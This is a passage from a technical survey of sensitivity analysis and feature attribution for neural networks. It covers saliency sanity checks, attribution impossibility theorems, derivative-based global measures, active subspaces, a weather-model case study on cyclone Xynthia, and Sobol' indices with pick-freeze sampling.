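Passing these tests is weak evidence for a method, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless numbers would also pass, as long as different weights gave different numbers. Failing them is more serious, although *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result depends on the data. It combined several objects in each image and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the object that determined the label and passed the modified checks, as did the plain gradient.

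Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier and infers from the low similarity that the highlighted regions are the regions the model uses. That conclusion seems too strong, because the test can show that a map depends on the weights without showing that it describes their effect correctly.

### Theoretical limits on attribution

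Integrated Gradients satisfies attractive axioms but can fail to show how a small change in an input would affect the output. For example, two functions of one input can both be 0 at the baseline $x=0$ and 1 at $x=1$. One is $f(x)=x$, and the other, $g$, rises at rate 3 to reach 1.5 at $x=0.5$ and then falls at rate 1. With one input, completeness requires the attribution to equal the change in output, so Integrated Gradients gives 1 for both functions at $x=1$. But raising $x$ a little further increases $f$ and decreases $g$, as their derivatives there, 1 and −1, show.

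*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem about this weakness for methods that are both complete and linear. Linear here means that when the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, the attribution to an input depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients meets both conditions, and so does SHAP, which divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. The theorem limits how well a user can tell from such an attribution whether a model's output rises or falls near a given input. For models as flexible as typical neural networks, the worst-case chance of recognising a rise and the worst-case chance of recognising a fall sum to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The proof changes a model far from the input of interest so that the attribution takes any chosen value,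 while the model's behaviour near that input stays the same.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and checked whether the attributions could be used to predict the direction of the response, or whether it would be unusually large. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in nearly every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On images, every method was close to guessing.

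Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient perfectly detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided that the change is small enough. For larger changes, they recommend running the model on many altered inputs. In one of their examples, which assumes a limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to find out whether ten watermark pixels affect the output, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90 percent. These results show that we cannot infer from a large positive contribution in Integrated Gradients what would happen if the feature increased, but they do not refute the method as an account of contribution relative to a baseline.

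*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit on ranking inputs. When two inputs are strongly correlated, equally accurate models can rank them in opposite orders. A ranking that reflects each model faithfully will therefore change from model to model, unless it leaves some pairs unranked. The proof is computer-checked and covers any ranking method, including those that use derivatives. The limit matters to anyone who treats one network's ranking as a fact about the data, but not to someone asking only about that network.

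### The objection to derivatives at one nominal point

Specialists in sensitivity analysis have a more basic objection to derivatives. In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that 42 percent failed to explore the range of inputs properly. They object to taking derivatives at a nominal point, the set of values that a modeller regards as standard, and to varying one input at a time. They conclude that first derivatives validly measure sensitivity only in linear models, because in a nonlinear model the derivative depends on where it is measured and, if inputs interact, on the values of the other inputs. Kucherenko (2025) makes the same point in *The history of Derivative based Global Sensitivity Analysis*, although he has helped to develop measures that average derivatives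 over many input points.

Saltelli and colleagues support their case by noting that if one starts at the centre of a ten-dimensional cube and moves one input at a time, every point lies within a sphere that takes up only 0.25 percent of the cube. The percentage exaggerates the contrast with other designs, since any finite set of points has zero volume. But the region outside the sphere contains the cases in which several inputs are far from their standard values together, where interactions have their largest effects. In the running example, moving one input at a time from the origin would never reveal that $x_2$ and $x_3$ matter.

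The objection is sound when the question is how to divide the uncertainty in an output among the uncertain inputs, as it is for Saltelli and colleagues. They acknowledge other uses of sensitivity analysis, such as improving an engineering design, but left them out of their review. A homeowner who asks about extra land already knows where the house is, so the average value of an extra square foot in the two-input house-price model, 200 dollars, would mislead owners both inland (100) and at the shore (300). For a single prediction, the local question is the right one, and the derivative answers it for small changes, even in nonlinear models. For a large extension, running the network on the enlarged house is better than multiplying a derivative by a thousand square feet.

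Researchers sometimes choose a local method because a global one would take too much computation. In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) calculated Sobol' indices for a diabetes classifier with eight inputs, but used small pixel changes for an image classifier because the global method was impractical with so many inputs. They found the maps interesting but could draw few firm conclusions from them. Saving computation is a poor reason to change the question, and a local map cannot show which pixels matter across a whole set of images.

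### A weather model and cyclone Xynthia

In weather forecasting, the local question is the useful one. Forecasters want to know which features of today's atmosphere will most affect a particular storm, because errors in measuring those features will reduce the forecast's accuracy the most. For physics-based models, they compute these sensitivities with an adjoint, a separately written program that carries derivatives backward through a linearised version of the model. Higgs (2026) notes that this closely resembles using backpropagation to explain a neural network's output.

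Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, compared the two approaches on cyclone Xynthia, which hit Europe in February 2010. Their network, the Spherical Fourier Neural Operator, takes 73 weather variables on a global quarter-degree grid, about 75 million numbers, and predicts the same variables six hours later. They ran it for six steps, feeding each output into the next step, to get a 36-hour forecast. From the predicted winds they calculated the average kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay, then backpropagated from this single number through all six steps to the initial weather. The single backward pass took minutes on one processor.

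The resulting maps closely resembled those from an earlier adjoint study of the storm. Both showed high sensitivity to moisture along a narrow filament west of the Azores, inside a long band of moist air called an atmospheric river. Both also had an S-shaped pattern of sensitivity to the north–south wind off Portugal. The network's maps were coarser, with generally lower peaks.

Baño-Medina and colleagues then tested whether the derivatives predicted the effect of realistic changes. They added a pattern derived from the sensitivities to the initial weather, scaled to the typical size of errors in the initial conditions (at most about 1 metre per second for wind and 1 degree for temperature). This raised the kinetic energy in the bay by up to 70 m²/s², in a storm where it exceeded 200, and subtracting the pattern lowered it by up to 70. Comparing the two responses is a good check on the Taylor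 approximation, because reversing a change reverses the linear part of the response but not the quadratic part. The running example fails this check at the origin, where moving $x_2$ and $x_3$ both by 2 or both by −2 raises the output by 4.

The check covers only one combined pattern, so it does not confirm every detail of the maps, and some details look wrong. The network's output was sensitive to conditions high in the atmosphere, and Baño-Medina and colleagues know of no physical reason for this sensitivity. The output also depended heavily on geopotential, which describes the height of surfaces of equal pressure, and this dependence partly masked the influence of the other variables. Sea-level pressure changed less than in the adjoint study.

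The similarity of the maps is also a visual judgement, because the two models differ in their starting data, variables and resolution. In addition, the network's training data included Xynthia, although the storm made up only 0.01 percent of the samples. The study gives good reason to think the network learned sensible relationships for this storm at 36 hours. A broader answer to the question in its title would need many more storms.

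The researchers' institute, CW3E (2025), expects such maps to help decide where to send aircraft for extra measurements before a storm. Baño-Medina and colleagues also hope to use them for forecasts beyond five days, where adjoint models become unreliable, because they say backpropagation doesn't assume linearity. Backpropagation does give the derivative of the full nonlinear forecast, but using that derivative to predict the effect of a measurement error still assumes a nearly linear response. Repeating the test with added and subtracted patterns at five days would show whether the response is close enough to linear.

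## How derivatives at many inputs are combined into one measure

Averaging derivatives over the input distribution turns local sensitivity into a global measure. An analyst draws many points from the distribution or takes the rows of a dataset, computes the Jacobian at each point, and summarises the derivatives for each input. The result depends on the summary chosen. Four common summaries are shown below for the running example, $f = x_1 + x_2x_3$, where $\partial_i f$ is the partial derivative with respect to input $i$.

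| Summary | Formula | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $m_i = E[\partial_i f]$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute value | $E\,\lvert\partial_i f\rvert$ | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Standard deviation | $\sqrt{E[(\partial_i f - m_i)^2]}$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean squared derivative | $\nu_i = E[(\partial_i f)^2]$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mean derivative gives the average direction and rate of the response. It is zero for $x_2$ because the derivative is $x_3$, which is negative as often as it is positive. Ranking the inputs by their mean derivatives, even over a million points, would discard $x_2$ and $x_3$, as would ranking them by their derivatives at the origin.

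The mean absolute value avoids this cancellation by ignoring signs. The standard deviation measures how much an input's effect varies from point to point. The mean squared derivative $\nu_i$ reflects both the mean effect and its variation, since it equals the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation. It comes entirely from the mean for $x_1$ and entirely from the variation for $x_2$. In the two-input house-price model, the derivatives for size have a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so $\nu$ is $200^2 + 100^2 = 50{,}000$.

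The derivatives with respect to an input can have a large standard deviation because the output is nonlinear in that input or because the input interacts with another, and the standard deviation alone is not enough to tell which. *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* takes a large standard deviation as a sign of nonlinearity, but in the running example the output is linear in $x_2$ for any fixed $x_3$, and the standard deviation comes from the interaction between them.

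$\nu_i$ is called a derivative-based global sensitivity measure, or DGSM. It has received the most theoretical study, partly because it gives an upper bound on the part of the output variance that involves input $i$. In *NeuralSens*, "mean squared sensitivity" means $\sqrt{\nu_i}$, not $\nu_i$. The square root doesn't change the ranking of the inputs, but an input with nine times the $\nu_i$ of another has only three times its score. $\nu_i$ also depends on the units, more strongly than the derivatives do. Measuring size in square feet instead of thousands of square feet divides the derivatives with respect to size by a thousand and $\nu_i$ by a million.

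For the running example, sampling works well. With 1,000 random inputs, the estimate of $\nu_2$ has a standard error of about 0.045.

### Morris's elementary effects

The idea of averaging local effects is older than $\nu_i$. Morris (1991), in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, proposed a way to find the few important inputs of a slow simulation without computing derivatives. Each input is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and can take only a few evenly spaced values. An elementary effect is the slope over one large step $\Delta$ between those values:

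$$EE_i(x) = \frac{f(x + \Delta e_i) - f(x)}{\Delta}.$$

The procedure starts at a random grid point and changes one input at a time, keeping each change, so $d+1$ runs give one elementary effect for each of $d$ inputs. Repeating this from $R$ random starting points takes $R(d+1)$ runs. For the 68 inputs of the Merced network, ten repetitions would take 690 runs.

Morris used the mean and standard deviation of the effects together. *Designs for Estimating Elementary Effects of Simulator Experiments* (2013) explains that an input has little influence if both are small and a strong linear effect if only the mean is large. A large standard deviation indicates curvature or an interaction, whatever the mean. In the running example, the elementary effect of $x_2$ equals $x_3$ for any step size. Its mean is therefore close to zero but its standard deviation is not, so an analyst who looked only at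 the mean could wrongly discard $x_2$.

However, ranking inputs requires a single number for each. In *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007) obtained one, called $\mu^*$, by averaging the absolute values of an input's elementary effects. As the step shrinks, an elementary effect approaches the partial derivative and $\mu^*$ approaches the mean absolute derivative. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, therefore treat $\nu_i$ and related measures as a generalisation of Morris's method. They consider these measures more accurate because large steps between fixed grid values can miss narrow effects. For example, if the output has a bump about 0.05 wide in the middle of an input's range and the grid values are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, no run lands on the bump and every elementary effect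 is zero. If a few hundred derivatives were taken at random points instead, some would almost certainly fall on the bump.

### α-curves

The mean absolute derivative and $\sqrt{\nu_i}$ belong to a larger family. In *Metric Tools*, Pizarroso and colleagues take the absolute derivatives at $N$ data points and compute their generalised mean,

$$M_\alpha = \left(\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N \left|\partial_i f(x^{(k)})\right|^\alpha\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

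Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the mean absolute derivative, and $\alpha = 2$ gives $\sqrt{\nu_i}$. As $\alpha$ grows, $M_\alpha$ depends more on the largest derivatives, and in the limit it equals the largest absolute derivative. The α-curves plot $M_\alpha$ against $\alpha$ for each input.

The curves never fall as $\alpha$ increases. For $\beta > \alpha$, raising a positive number to the power $\beta/\alpha$ is convex, so the average of the raised numbers is at least as large as the raised average. Applying this to the values $|\partial_i f|^\alpha$ gives $M_\beta \ge M_\alpha$. The curve is flat only if the derivative has the same size at every data point. Pizarroso and colleagues therefore read a flat curve as a linear effect, which is right for the smooth functions they assume. But a ReLU network can have a flat curve when the effect is nonlinear. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$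 equals $|x|$, whose slope is −1 for negative $x$ and 1 for positive $x$.

In the running example, the curve for $x_1$ stays at 1. The curve for $x_2$ starts at 0.80, reaches 1 at $\alpha=2$ and is about 2.5 at $\alpha=16$. Which input matters more therefore depends on $\alpha$, and the two happen to tie at $\alpha=2$, the value that corresponds to $\nu_i$.

Pizarroso and colleagues justify the whole family of measures by asking how much the outputs could change in total if one input changed slightly at every data point. The answer depends on how the input and output changes are measured. If each input change is limited to a given size and the output changes are added up, the worst case is proportional to $M_1$. If instead the total size of the input changes is fixed, the worst case changes the input only at the most sensitive point, and the result is the maximum derivative. This shows that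 each value of $\alpha$ corresponds to some way of measuring the changes, but not which one an analyst should use.

Their main test uses eight independent standard normal inputs, five of them irrelevant, and the function

$$Y = X_1^2 + 2X_2 + 0.1\sqrt[3]{X_3}.$$

With 50,000 samples and exact derivatives, $\sqrt{\nu_i}$, SHAP and input permutation (shuffling one input's values and measuring the loss of accuracy) all gave $X_3$ little importance. But its α-curve rose steeply for $\alpha > 4$ and passed the curve for $X_2$, because the cube root is extremely steep near zero. Pizarroso and colleagues conclude that changing $X_3$ in this region causes large changes in $Y$, which the other methods do not detect.

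Although the slope is steep, moving $X_3$ from −0.001 to 0.001 raises $Y$ by only 0.02, while the standard deviation of $Y$ is about 2.5. A high α-curve can reveal a region where an input dominates the output, such as a threshold in a control system, or a region so narrow that it hardly matters, and the curve alone doesn't distinguish the two.

For a small network predicting California house prices, the derivatives ranked longitude and latitude as the most important inputs, while SHAP ranked the average number of bedrooms first and gave location very little importance. Pizarroso and colleagues prefer the derivative ranking because a map shows the highest prices around San Francisco and Los Angeles. But the map is evidence about the housing market, whereas both methods are meant to measure how the network uses its inputs. Pizarroso and colleagues also ran SHAP on only 1,000 randomly chosen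 rows because using all of them would have taken too long. Permutation gave longitude and latitude negative importance, meaning that the network predicted better when those values were shuffled. They suspect that the way the values were shuffled caused this result. If the result is right, the network was using location badly, and its large derivatives would partly reflect error. The comparison leaves open which ranking describes the network better.

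### When a sample of derivatives misleads

In the cube-root test, $\nu_3$ is infinite even though $X_3$ accounts for only about 0.13 percent of the variance of $Y$. The derivative with respect to $X_3$ is $\tfrac{1}{30}|X_3|^{-2/3}$, so its square behaves like $|X_3|^{-4/3}$ near zero. The area under $x^{-4/3}$ between a small number $\varepsilon$ and 1 is $3(\varepsilon^{-1/3} - 1)$, which grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Kucherenko and Iooss rule out such cases by requiring that the squared derivative have a finite average. The theorem behind the α-curves also excludes the cube root, because it assumes a twice continuously differentiable function and the cube root is not differentiable at zero.

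A computer will still return a finite estimate of $\nu_3$. With 50,000 samples, it is typically around 0.15, against 4 for each of $X_1$ and $X_2$, so $X_3$ looks unimportant. But the estimate depends mostly on the few samples closest to zero, and it does not converge as samples are added. A thousand times as many samples make it about ten times as large, and after roughly a billion samples, $X_3$ would look as important as the other two. The α-curve for $X_3$ has the same problem at every $\alpha$ from 1.5 upwards. The closest of 50,000 samples to zero is typically about 0.00002 away, where the derivative is about 45, and a larger sample would probably contain a higher maximum.

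A network with finite weights and standard activation functions has bounded slopes, so over any input distribution its $\nu_i$ is finite. It may still be hard to estimate. Take a single sigmoid unit with slope parameter 1,000,

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1000(x-0.5)}},$$

and let $x$ be uniform between 0 and 1. The output jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 around $x = 0.5$ and is nearly constant elsewhere. Since $s' = 1000\,s(1-s)$, the mean squared derivative is

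$$\nu = \int_0^1 (s')^2\,dx \approx 1000\int_0^1 s(1-s)\,ds = \frac{1000}{6} \approx 167.$$

Nearly all of $\nu$ comes from points within 0.01 of the step. A random point has a 98 percent chance of falling outside that interval, so about 13 percent of samples of 100 points ($0.98^{100}$) have none inside it. Those samples give an estimate below 0.003, and the standard error calculated from them is also misleadingly small because all their derivatives are close to zero. In a sample of the same size, a single point exactly on the step adds 625 to the average. Reducing the standard error to 10 percent of $\nu$ takes about 26,000 points.

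Morris's large steps do better here. With the same four grid values as before and a step of 2/3, every step crosses the jump, and every elementary effect is 1.5. But large steps miss narrow bumps, while small steps miss abrupt jumps like this one, so both sizes are worth trying when a network may have learned a sharp threshold.

Large steps also help with noisy simulations. Yue and Ökten (2025), in *Global Activity Scores*, added random noise to the function

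$$f(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i z_i + 10(z_1z_2 - z_9z_{10}),$$

with inputs uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, and estimated derivatives from steps of 0.001. Without noise, $\nu_i$ ranges from 9 to 108. Noise with a standard deviation of just 0.01 adds 200 to every one of these values, because dividing the difference between two noisy outputs by 0.001 multiplies the noise by a thousand. The ranking mostly survived but the proportions did not, and with ten times as much noise $\nu_i$ failed to identify the important inputs. The ranking by $\mu^*$ stayed consistent with that from Sobol' indices. This particular problem does not affect a network in evaluation mode, where the output has no random noise and automatic differentiation takes no step.

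Averages of derivatives can also understate an input's importance when no noise is added. Yue and Ökten modelled the voltage at one point of a 14-node power grid, with large random variation in the power at each node. The power at node 4 contributes to 22 percent of the voltage's variance, the second-largest share of any node, but its share of the summed $\nu_i$ was at most 0.00003. They attribute this to the large variation in the inputs. A few points where the voltage changes extremely steeply with another node's power would produce the same pattern, since they would dominate the sum.

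### Active subspaces and activity scores

All the summaries so far treat each input separately. A function may depend on many inputs but only through a few combinations of them, and Constantine and Diaz (2015), in *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces*, describe how to find those combinations from the matrix

$$C = E[\nabla f\,\nabla f^{\mathsf T}],$$

where $\nabla f$ is the gradient, the list of partial derivatives written as a column. The diagonal entries of $C$ are the $\nu_i$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the average product of the derivatives for inputs $i$ and $j$.

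The next step is to find the eigenvectors of $C$, which are perpendicular directions $w_1, w_2, \dots$ in the input space, and their eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \cdots$. Each eigenvalue is the mean squared derivative along its direction, so if an eigenvalue is zero, moving in that direction never changes the output. If a large gap follows the first $n$ eigenvalues, the first $n$ directions span the active subspace, and a function of the input's coordinates along those directions can approximate $f$. A small gap also makes the directions hard to estimate from a sample.

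Kucherenko gives an example with 100 inputs, $f = (\sum c_i x_i)^2$, in which ten coefficients range from 5 to 95 and the other 90 are 1. Discarding the unimportant inputs leaves ten. But the gradient is $2(\sum c_i x_i)\,c$, which is always a multiple of the coefficient vector $c$, so a single combination of the inputs is enough. *Overcoming global sensitivity limitations* (2025) calls the first approach subset-based reduction and the second subspace-based reduction, and describes the second as a significant advantage over methods that only rank inputs. A network's structure can also guarantee some reduction. If the first layer has 5 units and the network has 68 inputs, every gradient is a combination of 5 weight vectors, so at least 63 of the 68 eigenvalues are zero.

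A combination such as three parts cloud parameter to two parts radiation parameter may mean little to a climate scientist, so Constantine and Diaz convert the directions back into scores for the original inputs. The activity score of input $i$ is

$$a_i(n) = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\lambda_j w_{ij}^2,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the component of direction $j$ along input $i$. Using all the directions gives exactly $\nu_i$, and using fewer gives at most $\nu_i$. An activity score is therefore a mean squared derivative with the minor directions left out.

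Activity scores that leave out some directions can miss interactions. In Yue and Ökten's noise-free function, one direction accounts for 93 percent of the sum of the eigenvalues, which meets their threshold of 90 percent. Inputs 1 and 3 have nearly equal values of $\nu_1 = 9.3$ and $\nu_3 = 9$, but their activity scores for that one direction are about 1 and 8.9. Most of $\nu_1$ comes from input 1's interaction with input 2, while input 3 has no interactions.

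The running example has no active subspace. The average products of its different derivatives, $E[x_3]$, $E[x_2]$ and $E[x_2x_3]$, are all zero, so $C$ is the identity matrix. Every eigenvalue is 1, so no direction is more important than any other. A program asked for one direction might return any of them, and if it returns $x_1$, the scores are (1, 0, 0). Constantine and Diaz warn about the same failure with $(x_1^2+x_2^2)/2$, where the scores can be 1/3 and 0 even though the two inputs are interchangeable.

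Constantine and Diaz also tested activity scores on a formula with seven inputs for the cycle time of a piston. Surface area ranked first and initial gas volume second by every measure. The spring coefficient ranked third by $\nu_i$ but fourth by activity score, behind the piston's weight, though both inputs are so minor that the difference hardly matters. Activity scores seem to add little to $\nu_i$ for ranking inputs. Constantine and Diaz do not claim that the scores are superior, and they note that computing $\nu_i$ takes a comparable number of gradients and no eigenvectors. The active subspace is more useful for building a surrogate with fewer inputs.

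To cope with noise, Yue and Ökten use global activity scores, which replace the derivatives in $C$ with slopes between randomly chosen values of each input. On the power grid, these scores gave a ranking close to the variance-based one, but on the ten-input function they too deteriorated at the highest noise level.

### A derivative-based Shapley value

*Derivative-based Shapley value for global sensitivity analysis and machine learning explainability* (Duan and Ökten, 2023) proposes a measure that also uses the off-diagonal entries of $C$. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a total among players by averaging what each player adds to every possible group of the others. SHAP applies this method to predictions, but computing Shapley values exactly generally requires considering $2^d$ groups of $d$ inputs.

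Duan and Ökten define the importance of a group of inputs as the sum of $|C_{ij}|$ over all its members and pairs of members, counting each pair once. Adding an input to a group then adds its own $\nu_i$ and one term for each member already there. Each pair's term appears only when both inputs are present, so the Shapley value splits it equally between them. The result needs no sum over groups:

$$\phi_i = \nu_i + \frac12\sum_{j\ne i}|C_{ij}|.$$

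For $f = 3x_1 + x_2$, the derivatives are always 3 and 1, so $\nu = (9, 1)$ and $C_{12} = 3$. The Shapley values are 10.5 and 2.5, which give the second input a 19 percent share, compared with 10 percent under $\nu$. The absolute value signs are needed because without them the second input of $f = 3x_1 - x_2$ would have an importance of −0.5.

The extra terms $C_{ij}$ measure whether two derivatives tend to be large together and with consistent signs. Duan and Ökten present these terms as a way to include interactions, but the two examples contradict this. The linear function has a large $C_{12}$ and no interaction. In the running example, an interaction accounts for half the variance, yet $C_{23} = 0$, so the Shapley values are (1, 1, 1). Detecting an interaction requires the mixed second derivative or a comparison of outputs when both inputs change.

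The method is fast, however. Duan and Ökten trained a support vector model, which is not a neural network, to predict Boston house prices from eight inputs. Their derivative-based measure took 6.81 seconds with 10,000 random inputs. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates the values by linear regression, took 3,676 seconds with 50 background samples and 3.7 hours with 490. Both methods ranked the number of rooms and the percentage of lower-status residents as the two most important inputs, and with 490 samples they also agreed on the third and fourth. The comparison is somewhat unequal because KernelSHAP explains individual predictions, while their measure gives only one overall score per input.

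The methods disagreed on a second model, built by gradient boosting, and using more background samples did not resolve the disagreement. Gradient boosting usually adds up decision trees, whose output is piecewise constant, with a slope of zero almost everywhere. Duan and Ökten estimated derivatives from steps of 0.000001, which almost never cross a jump in the output. When one does, the estimated slope is the height of the jump multiplied by a million. If their model used trees, its derivative-based ranking probably depended on the few steps that happened to cross a jump, much as the estimate for the steep sigmoid depends on the few points that land on its steep section.

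## How Sobol' indices divide the output's variance, and how they are estimated

Sobol' indices use a network's outputs, not its derivatives. Steep thresholds and piecewise-constant models therefore cause no special difficulty, although they can make an average of derivatives unreliable. The indices require an input distribution, and the standard definition also requires independent inputs, because otherwise the variance does not divide into separate contributions from the inputs and their interactions.

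### Splitting a function into terms

One can write any function with a finite output variance as a constant plus a term for each input, a term for each pair of inputs, and so on up to a single term for all $d$ inputs together:

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j) + \cdots + f_{1\ldots d}(x_1,\ldots,x_d).$$

The constant is the mean output, $f_0 = E[f]$. The other terms come from conditional expectations:

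$$f_i = E[f \mid x_i] - f_0, \qquad f_{ij} = E[f \mid x_i, x_j] - f_i - f_j - f_0.$$

$f_i$ is how much knowing $x_i$ shifts the expected output, and $f_{ij}$ is the further shift from knowing $x_i$ and $x_j$ together. Terms for three or more inputs follow the same pattern, and the last term is whatever remains, so the sum always equals $f$ exactly. There are $2^d$ terms in all, or 8 for the running example and about $3 \times 10^{20}$ for the Merced network.

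In the two-input house-price model, the mean price is 350. Inland houses average 250 and shore houses 450, so the term for location is −100 for inland houses and +100 for shore houses. The term for size takes the same two values. For a large house at the shore, the mean and these two terms add up to 550. The model's price is 600, so the pair term is 50. It is also 50 for a small inland house, and −50 for the other two kinds.

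The pair term contains only part of the product $200ab$ in the model's formula. Moving a house to the shore adds 200 to its price on average, and half of that comes from the product. The decomposition assigns this average effect to location alone, so the pair term contains only the departures from it.

The variance splits because every term averages to zero over each of its own inputs. The pair term, for example, is 50 and −50 for the two sizes of inland house. Now multiply two different terms together. At least one input must appear in one of them and not in the other. Since the inputs are independent, we can average the product over that input first, with all the others fixed. One factor stays constant while the other averages to zero, so the whole product has a mean of zero. Terms with this property are called orthogonal. Squaring $f - f_0$ and averaging then removes all the cross products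 and leaves

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \sum_i V_i + \sum_{i<j} V_{ij} + \cdots + V_{1\ldots d},$$

where each $V$ is the variance of the corresponding term. In the house-price model, 10,000 + 10,000 + 2,500 gives the total of 22,500.

### First-order, interaction and total indices

Dividing each part by the total variance gives the Sobol' indices. The first-order index is $S_i = V_i/\mathrm{Var}(f)$, and the interaction index for a pair is $S_{ij} = V_{ij}/\mathrm{Var}(f)$. The total index $S_{Ti}$ adds up the indices of all the terms that contain input $i$. It has a simpler form that avoids listing them:

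$$S_{Ti} = \frac{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid x_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)},$$

where $x_{\sim i}$ stands for all the inputs except $x_i$. The first-order index is the fraction by which the output variance would fall, on average, if we learned the value of $x_i$. The total index is the fraction that would remain, on average, if we learned everything else.

In the running example, $f = x_1 + x_2x_3$ with independent standard normal inputs, the mean is 0. The expected output given $x_1$ is $x_1$, so $f_1 = x_1$, with variance 1. The expected output given $x_2$ is $x_2$ times the mean of $x_3$, which is 0, so $f_2 = 0$, and by symmetry $f_3 = 0$. The pair term $f_{23}$ is $x_2x_3$, with variance $E[x_2^2]\,E[x_3^2] = 1$, and the remaining terms are zero. The total variance is 2, so $S_1 = S_{23} = 1/2$.

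| Index | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Total | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |

The total indices sum to 1.5 because the interaction counts once for $x_2$ and once for $x_3$. In general, first-order indices sum to at most 1 and total indices to at least 1, and both sums equal 1 only if the inputs don't interact. An input's first-order index never exceeds its total index.

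*A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) describes first-order indices as a way to rank inputs by their contribution to the output's uncertainty, and total indices as a way to find inputs that an analyst can fix without losing much. Using first-order indices to decide which inputs to fix is a mistake. In the running example, it would lead the analyst to fix $x_2$ and $x_3$, as would using the Jacobian at the origin.

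These values depend on the input distribution. If the mean of $x_3$ were 1 instead of 0, the output variance would be 3. Input $x_1$, input $x_2$ and the interaction would each account for a third of it, and the total index of $x_2$ would rise to 2/3.

### What the indices respond to and what they leave out

Rescaling an input does not change its indices, although it does change the mean squared derivative $\nu_i$. A house's size in square feet carries the same information as its size in thousands of square feet, so the average price given the size and the variance of those averages stay the same. The same holds for the logarithm of size and any other increasing transformation, as long as the distribution of houses stays the same. The indices can change if the analyst chooses a new distribution over the transformed input. If sizes run from 1,000 to 4,000 square feet, a uniform distribution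 over size puts a third of the houses below 2,000, while a uniform distribution over the logarithm of size puts half of them there.

Changing the output's units or adding a constant to it doesn't affect the Sobol' indices, but a nonlinear transformation does. If the house-price model returned the logarithm of the price, the interaction's share of the variance would drop from 11 percent to about 3 percent. The Merced network does predict a logarithm, so its Sobol' indices would describe the variation in log price. A classifier's indices can also differ between the probability and the log-odds, and may even rank the inputs differently.

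A share of variance has no sign, so a Sobol' index doesn't show whether the output rises or falls as an input increases. The function $-x_1 + x_2x_3$ has the same indices as the running example, although its output falls as $x_1$ rises. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* acknowledges this limitation and offers a variant that takes its sign from the change in the classifier's score when one region of the image is hidden.

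The indices also do not show where in the input space an effect occurs. A model with a single input has an index of 1 whether its output rises steadily, oscillates or jumps at a threshold. With independent inputs, plotting $f_0 + f_i$ against $x_i$ gives the partial dependence curve, which shows the direction and location of the main effect of $x_i$ but not of its interactions.

Variance is only one measure of how an output varies, and an input's share of it may not reflect how much that input contributes to extreme outputs. Suppose the output is $u + z$, where $z$ is standard normal and $u$ is 10 in one case out of a hundred and 0 otherwise. The variance of $u$ is 0.99, so each input accounts for about half the total, yet nearly every output above 5 is due to $u$. According to the documentation of SALib, a widely used Python library for sensitivity analysis, variance-based methods may be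 unreliable when outputs are highly skewed or have several peaks. Classifier probabilities often have two peaks, near 0 and 1.

### Pick-freeze sampling

Computing a first-order index directly requires an average inside another average. With 1,000 values of $x_i$ and 1,000 draws of the other inputs for each, this takes a million evaluations per input. Pick-freeze sampling avoids the inner average by comparing outputs in pairs.

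If two input points share the value of $x_i$ and have independent values for everything else, their outputs are independent given $x_i$ and have the same conditional mean, $E[f \mid x_i]$. The covariance of the outputs is therefore $\mathrm{Var}(E[f \mid x_i])$, the numerator of $S_i$. Costa, Gadat and colleagues (2026), in *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis*, state this identity for any group of shared inputs and note that it does not require $f$ to be smooth. In the running example, the outputs have covariance 1 if the two points share only $x_1$. The covariance is 0 if they share only $x_2$, because $x_2x_3$ and $x_2x_3'$ agree in sign half the time.

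For the total index, the two points have the same value for every input except $x_i$. Half the average squared difference between two independent draws of a quantity is its variance, so half the average squared difference between the outputs at the two points is $E[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid x_{\sim i})]$.

An efficient design gets both kinds of pair from the same evaluations. It starts with two independent samples, $A$ and $B$, each a matrix with $N$ rows and a column for each of the $d$ inputs. For each input $i$, a further matrix $C^{(i)}$ copies $A$ but takes column $i$ from $B$. Each row of $C^{(i)}$ then shares only $x_i$ with the same row of $B$, and everything except $x_i$ with the same row of $A$. Jansen's estimators use the squared differences:

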